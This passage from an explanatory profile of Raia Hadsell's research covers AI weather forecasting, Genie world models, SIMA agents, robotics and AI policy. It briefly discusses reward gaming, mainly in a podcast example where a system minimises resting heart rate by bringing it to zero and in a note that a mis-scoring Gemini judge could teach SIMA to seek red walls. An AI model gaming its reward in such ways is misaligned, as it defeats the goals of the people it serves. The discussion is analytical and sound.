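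In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, nearly double the local maximum of 33 in GraphCast's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Its training data contained storms of the same type, and at least as strong, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The team's experiments suggested that the model had learned from those storms, and the team found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker ones. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm well.

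The patterns a model learns from past weather can carry over from one place to another, but probably not to storms stronger than any in the record. Physics-based models have an advantage for such storms because their equations still apply. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models did better on record-breaking extremes.

In their 2026 paper, Alet and colleagues wrote that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. The results show that a model can forecast intense storms well after training on many of them, but they don't resolve Sun's objection, because the cyclone database already includes category 5 storms.

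Larger ensembles help with outcomes that are rare but have happened before. In 2026 the laboratory began producing 1,000 possible futures for each cyclone, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). A one-in-200 outcome would appear in about five of those, but probably in none of a set of 50.

There is some evidence that generative models can go beyond what they were trained on. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld the longest and most intense storms from its training data, and the model still generated many storms in that range. However, generating a realistic extreme storm is easier than forecasting when and where a real one will occur.

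### Specialised models and language models

These weather papers show that specialised AI can beat physics-based simulation. None of them compares its model with a general language model, so they don't establish Hadsell's case for models beyond language.

A result in biology, another of her examples, bears more directly on that claim. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, usually a job for specialised models, by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a *Nature* news report.

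Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose candidates, so OpenAI didn't show that a general model can replace them. But the result counts against the view, as Air Street Press summarised it, that the next decade's progress has little to do with making chatbots bigger. General models can apparently do a growing part of the work and use specialised ones for the rest.

A better argument for Hadsell's position is that models like FGN take little compute to train. All four FGN networks together took about 2,000 chip-days, which is tiny by the standards of leading language models. A large laboratory could build many such models without taking much from its work on language. That is a good reason to do more of this research, but it doesn't mean the attention to language is wasted.

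### The role of scientists

Hadsell was more cautious in the abstract of her CERN talk. She wrote that AI had "established new paradigms for understanding our physical world", but that there were important questions about "the methods, the results, and the changing roles of scientists". She didn't answer them there, though the weather work suggests some possible answers.

Google DeepMind says it is still an open question how its model, FGN, predicts a cyclone's intensity so well from such coarse data. A smaller version with a 111-kilometre grid also performs well, which surprised scientists. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.83 between wind and pressure in FGN's forecasts, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. They cautioned that this doesn't show that the model has learned the physical mechanism.

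Scientists still have much to do in hurricane forecasting. Experts compile the storm records that made the cyclone model possible, and the NHC and its partners tested the new AI tools before using them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters also have to decide how much weight to give each model. When Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to the NHC's usual combinations of models in a retrospective test, track errors fell by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%. They concluded that physics-based models remain valuable for forecasting intensity. From 2023 to 2025, the NHC's forecasters detected a larger share of rapid intensifications than the models Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with, though Google DeepMind's model was available only in 2025.

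## Simulated worlds, robots and the path to AGI

### Rewards and environments

In a February 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, Hadsell and her colleague David Silver gave different views of how a machine might reach AGI. Silver, who had co-written the paper *Reward is Enough*, believed reinforcement learning alone could lead to AGI. In this method, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Hadsell, then director of robotics, had doubts. According to the excerpts in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), she asked "where do we get that reward from" and said it was hard to imagine a single reward that would drive learning everything else.

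Silver replied that the question was slightly off the mark, because almost any reward might produce amazing abilities if the environment is complex enough. A robot rewarded only for keeping its battery charged would just have to learn to roll across the floor in an empty room with a charger. In a city, it might have to open doors, read signs and persuade people to let it use a socket. Silver called the idea a hypothesis and said he couldn't guarantee that powerful enough learning algorithms exist.

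By June 2026 Hadsell was stressing environments too. According to Air Street Press's summary of her talk, better agents come from environments rich enough to keep producing new situations to learn from. That resembles Silver's reply, but it doesn't mean she changed her mind, because her doubt in 2022 was about the reward, which a richer environment doesn't supply. She had also worked on rich environments, such as the Street View version of Paris, long before the podcast.

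Silver later gave more attention to where rewards come from. In an April 2025 episode, he proposed that a person state a goal, such as better health. The system would turn it into measurements and revise them as the person gives feedback. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that a system told to minimise someone's resting heart rate could succeed by bringing it to zero. Silver thought human feedback could prevent this, but said it needed an enormous amount of research.

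### Why build worlds

DeepMind's early agents learned in Atari games, Go, StarCraft and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. People had to build each of these environments, and an agent that mastered one usually couldn't do much in another. In her April 2026 talk, Hadsell described how the question widened from how to train an agent to how to create an almost unlimited supply of environments to train it in. Google DeepMind (2024) had made the same case in its Genie 2 announcement, which lists her among the authors. It called the shortage of rich and varied training environments a traditional bottleneck for more general agents.

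A world model could remove that bottleneck, because its predictions can stand in for the environment. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Project Genie*, argues that AGI requires systems that can "navigate the diversity of the real world". In *Genie 3*, team members Ball and Spencer call world models a "key stepping stone" to AGI. Air Street Press uses the stronger word "central", but attributes that view to DeepMind and doesn't quote Hadsell.

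### The Genie models

The first Genie model learned from video of two-dimensional platform games. gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026) notes that the players' actions were unlabelled. This was the main difficulty, because the recordings showed what happened on the screen but not which buttons the players pressed.

The developers designed the model to learn its own set of controls. During training, one network received the frames up to a certain moment and the frame that came next, and encoded the change as one of only eight codes. Another network received the earlier frames and the code, and predicted the next frame. Eight codes can't carry the details of a picture, so training pushed the first network to use them for whatever best explained the change, which in a platform game is usually the player's move. One code might come to mean "go right" and another "jump". After training, a person chose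 the codes and the model generated the resulting frames.

The same trick could be useful for robots. The internet has a huge amount of video of people cooking, cleaning and repairing things, but the video doesn't record the commands behind their movements.

Hadsell said that Genie 1's worlds lasted only a few seconds, but were varied and responsive enough to justify training on more data and on 3D games. Later versions added the following:

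| Model | Published | What it added | How long a world lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | Early 2024 | Playable 2D worlds, with controls learned from unlabelled video | A few seconds |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D worlds, though too slow for real-time play | Up to 60 seconds, often less |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Real-time play, higher resolution, and text prompts that change the world during play | Several minutes |
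| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Sound, more realistic physics and human movement, and help from Gemini in planning events | About a minute |

Genie 2 switched to diffusion. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2's worlds often broke down before the 60-second limit and that Genie 3 raised the resolution from 360p to 720p. Hadsell demonstrated Genie 3's memory in an origami world, where she ran in one direction for a minute as an origami lizard, then returned to find the starting point unchanged. A training environment needs this consistency because an agent can't learn to fetch a tool from a shed if the shed has vanished by the time it returns.

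In May 2026 the team connected Genie to Street View. It turned a still panorama into a short video, changed the weather or added a character, and used the result as the opening frames of a world. A user could cross the Golden Gate Bridge, then dive into the water below while the bridge kept its shape. Hadsell was most excited about using it in education. A pupil could attend a historical event or follow a red blood cell around the body, with the model tied to a textbook chapter so that "no dragons will come in if we don't want them to".

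#### Genie 4

Hadsell is the first-named author of the post that introduced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). The post presents Genie 4 as a real-time simulation with sound, advanced physics and natural human motion, steered by Gemini models. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, lists Hang Qi and Diego Rivas first among the core contributors and thanks Hadsell and 13 others for guidance and support.

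A user starts with a text description or an image, then moves around with a keyboard and mouse and types further instructions as the scene unfolds. Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating video and other media, keeps the scene close to how real things look and behave. Other Gemini models interpret the instructions and plan sequences of events.

Google DeepMind is fairly open about the model's limits. Objects and details can drift or change, more noticeably in longer sessions and after several complex instructions. The model has trouble with several independent agents in one world, doesn't reproduce real places exactly, and often can't draw legible text unless the user's description includes the words. It supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, compared with the several minutes claimed for Genie 3. This may be because more realistic pictures and sound take more computation,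 but Google DeepMind's list of limits doesn't give a reason.

Before the launch, the laboratory tested whether Genie 4 would produce harmful or malicious content. It then gave the model to selected testers, who were still the only people with access when Gangwar (2026) reported on it on 28 October in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. Google has since opened it to some subscribers and outside developers. All its video and sound carry SynthID, an imperceptible watermark that helps people identify AI-generated material. These measures deal with what users might make, but not with what an agent might learn from practising in such worlds, which is a separate safety question that will matter more if Hadsell's plan works.

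### Do agents learn from generated worlds?

Google DeepMind's main test subject is SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games. The first version learned more than 600 skills, and researchers have tried it in worlds made by Genie 2 and Genie 3. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, Genie 3 responds to SIMA's actions but has no information about its goals. If SIMA is supposed to find a red door, the simulation doesn't record whether it did.

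A generated world has no score, so the question Hadsell asked in 2022 comes up again. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in November of that year, addresses this by having a Gemini model propose tasks and estimate how well the agent did. The agent's next version then trains on the scored attempts. The laboratory reported that this process also worked in newly created Genie worlds.

That is the closest thing to a direct test of Hadsell's argument, and the result supports it. It shows that an agent can improve in worlds that nobody built by hand, but not that practice in generated worlds is better than the same amount in ordinary games, or that the benefits continue as the number of worlds grows. The scoring is also a weak point, because if Gemini mistakenly gives credit for stopping in front of a red wall, SIMA will learn to look for red walls.

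An unlimited number of worlds also doesn't guarantee unlimited variety. A model trained on video can recombine the contents of that video in endless ways, but it may do badly on things missing from it. The weather models had this problem with storms stronger than any in the record.

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, found SIMA 2 interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. He said in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that playing in real time from the picture alone is "hard mode". He was open-minded about SIMA 2's value for robots but cautioned that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

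#### The Minecraft result

Another Google DeepMind experiment counts against the idea that capable agents need generated worlds. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four general-purpose coding agents into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the usual way to finish the game. The researchers assigned no roles and wrote no game logic. The agents divided up the work, shared what they learned through the game's chat and a common memory, and controlled their players by writing 2,783 programs. They died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

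These agents had no special training for Minecraft, and their main skills were planning and programming. Genie 4 couldn't have provided practice on this scale, because the run lasted more than 1,600 times as long as one Genie 4 session. But the agents used an existing software library that turns commands such as "go to this place" into movements, so they didn't have to play from the screen as SIMA does, let alone control a body. There was also only one run, on the Easy setting.

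The result suggests that world models matter less for planning and teamwork than for seeing and moving. Whether they are central to AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. If it means matching people at most cognitive tasks, general models may come close to that by writing text and code. Hadsell's case is much stronger if AGI must also include physical skill.

### A brain and a spine for robots

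Hadsell is frank about how hard robotics is. According to Air Street Press, she explained in June that Google DeepMind divides a robot's control into a "brain" and a "spine". The brain interprets the scene and plans, while the spine handles fast, fine movements that shouldn't have to wait for the brain.

The brain is Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a version of Gemini adapted for spatial understanding and using software tools. The spine is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and the brain's instructions and produces motor commands. If someone asks for a cup that is behind a bowl on a shelf, the brain locates the cup and plans to move the bowl first. The spine then makes the many small corrections that get the gripper around the bowl.

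Some tasks require the model to do more than recognise objects. Working with the robot maker Boston Dynamics, the laboratory wanted Spot, a four-legged robot, to read a small pressure gauge. The model had to recognise the gauge, call a tool to magnify the dial and then reason about what the needle's position meant.

Robotics is mainly short of data. Language models can learn from text people have already written, but few recordings exist of robots doing useful work. Hadsell described several ways to get more. A person can steer a robot by remote control, but this is expensive and produces a narrow range of examples. A physics simulator such as MuJoCo is cheaper. Ideally, robots would learn directly from internet video. World models can now also generate new footage of robots handling objects. Hadsell said you can't tell the real robot logs from the simulated ones.

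She added that data from one type of robot can help another, so pooling it improves performance "for free". There is good evidence for this part. In September 2025 the laboratory reported that skills its model had learned only on a two-armed table-top robot also worked on a humanoid, and vice versa. The gain is free only in that nobody has to collect the data again for each new robot.

The evidence that generated data helps is weaker. Such data can look like a real log without being useful for training, and Air Street Press gives no figures for how much the robots improved. A proper test would be to train two copies of a robot's control model on the same real data, add generated data for one of them, and compare the two on physical tasks.

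In Google DeepMind's own robotics demonstration with Genie 4, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the simulation runs. If a step is to lift the lid, Genie 4 should draw a robot lifting it. That could produce useful examples of what success looks like, but it can't test whether a real robot's motor commands would have raised the lid.

### Realistic pictures and real physics

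Critics object that a picture can be convincing without obeying the laws of physics. In *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, a TechRadar opinion piece, Eric Hal Schwartz argues that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean that AI understands the real one. Physical errors matter far more when training a robot than when someone is exploring a stained-glass landscape. A full kettle and an empty one can look the same but take different amounts of force to lift. If a simulator lets a loosely held cup stay in the gripper, a robot that trains there may learn a grip that drops real cups.

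A world model that follows instructions closely can also be prompted to simulate unrealistic events. In one of Google DeepMind's example prompts for Genie 4, a robot arm dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". This is harmless in a demonstration, but a robot trained on it could learn incorrect chemistry.

The best-known test of the objection is Physics-IQ, which Saman Motamed, Robert Geirhos and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published in January 2025. They filmed real events such as collisions and spills, gave video models the beginning of each, and compared the models' continuations with what had happened. A score of 100 meant that a continuation matched the real event as closely as a second real take did. No model reached 30, and the models that made the most realistic video were not the best at physics. Those models are now nearly two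 years old, so their scores are weak evidence about Genie 4. But the test also showed that realistic video can be physically inaccurate, so developers have to test realism and physical accuracy separately.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from the laboratory's Gemini Robotics team in December 2025. The team adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to respond to a robot's motor commands. It ran eight versions of its robot-control model on five tasks in this simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, including when the scene contained unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. It also helped the team find unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

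This success shows that a video model can be accurate enough to be useful in robotics. But ranking robots is easier than training them. If the simulator makes every grip slightly too secure, all eight versions benefit and their order may stay the same, but a robot trained in the simulator could learn to rely on that error. World models are therefore more reliable for testing robots than for training them, and generated training data will probably need regular checks against real trials.

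Jack Parker-Holder, one of Genie's developers, agrees with Hadsell that robots need realistic simulation but is cautious about the timing. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, he and his colleagues compared world models to the language models of 2021, the year before ChatGPT. According to the article, robotics teams are still working on getting robots to reliably grasp any object or walk on any surface.

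### Responsibility and public policy

In her April talk, Hadsell described DeepMind's mission as building AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity and said, "I really take that seriously". She concluded from this that the unit should solve problems "worth solving". She also thought it was important to consider how people change along with the technology.

This ties responsibility to the choice of problem. Better cyclone warnings easily pass that test, but the test is less helpful for a technology like Genie, which could be used to teach history or to produce convincing footage of events that never happened. Much then depends on later decisions, such as who gets access and whether the output carries a watermark.

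In November 2025 the UK government appointed Hadsell an AI ambassador, with a remit covering innovation and security. She said in April that she was proud of the post and described it as helping government, universities and industry to bridge "those gaps". She holds it alongside a senior job at Google, which has a large commercial interest in British AI policy. The government gets advice from someone who knows the technology well, but her employer's interests may differ from the public's on some questions.

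The published accounts of Hadsell's two 2026 talks don't mention misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or whether governments should pause or regulate AI development. Both talks were about research, so the omission doesn't show what she thinks about these issues. Her 2022 question about rewards is related to misalignment, because a badly chosen reward is one way to get a misaligned system, but she raised it as a problem for learning. The person who compiled the podcast excerpts, not Hadsell, worried that Silver's answer ignored the danger.

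Others at the laboratory have been more explicit. Hassabis told the same podcast in March 2022 that, as AGI came closer, it might be best to pause improvements in performance and study the systems in detail. The laboratory's paper on AGI safety, published in April 2025, treats misalignment as one of the main risks. Hadsell is not one of its authors.
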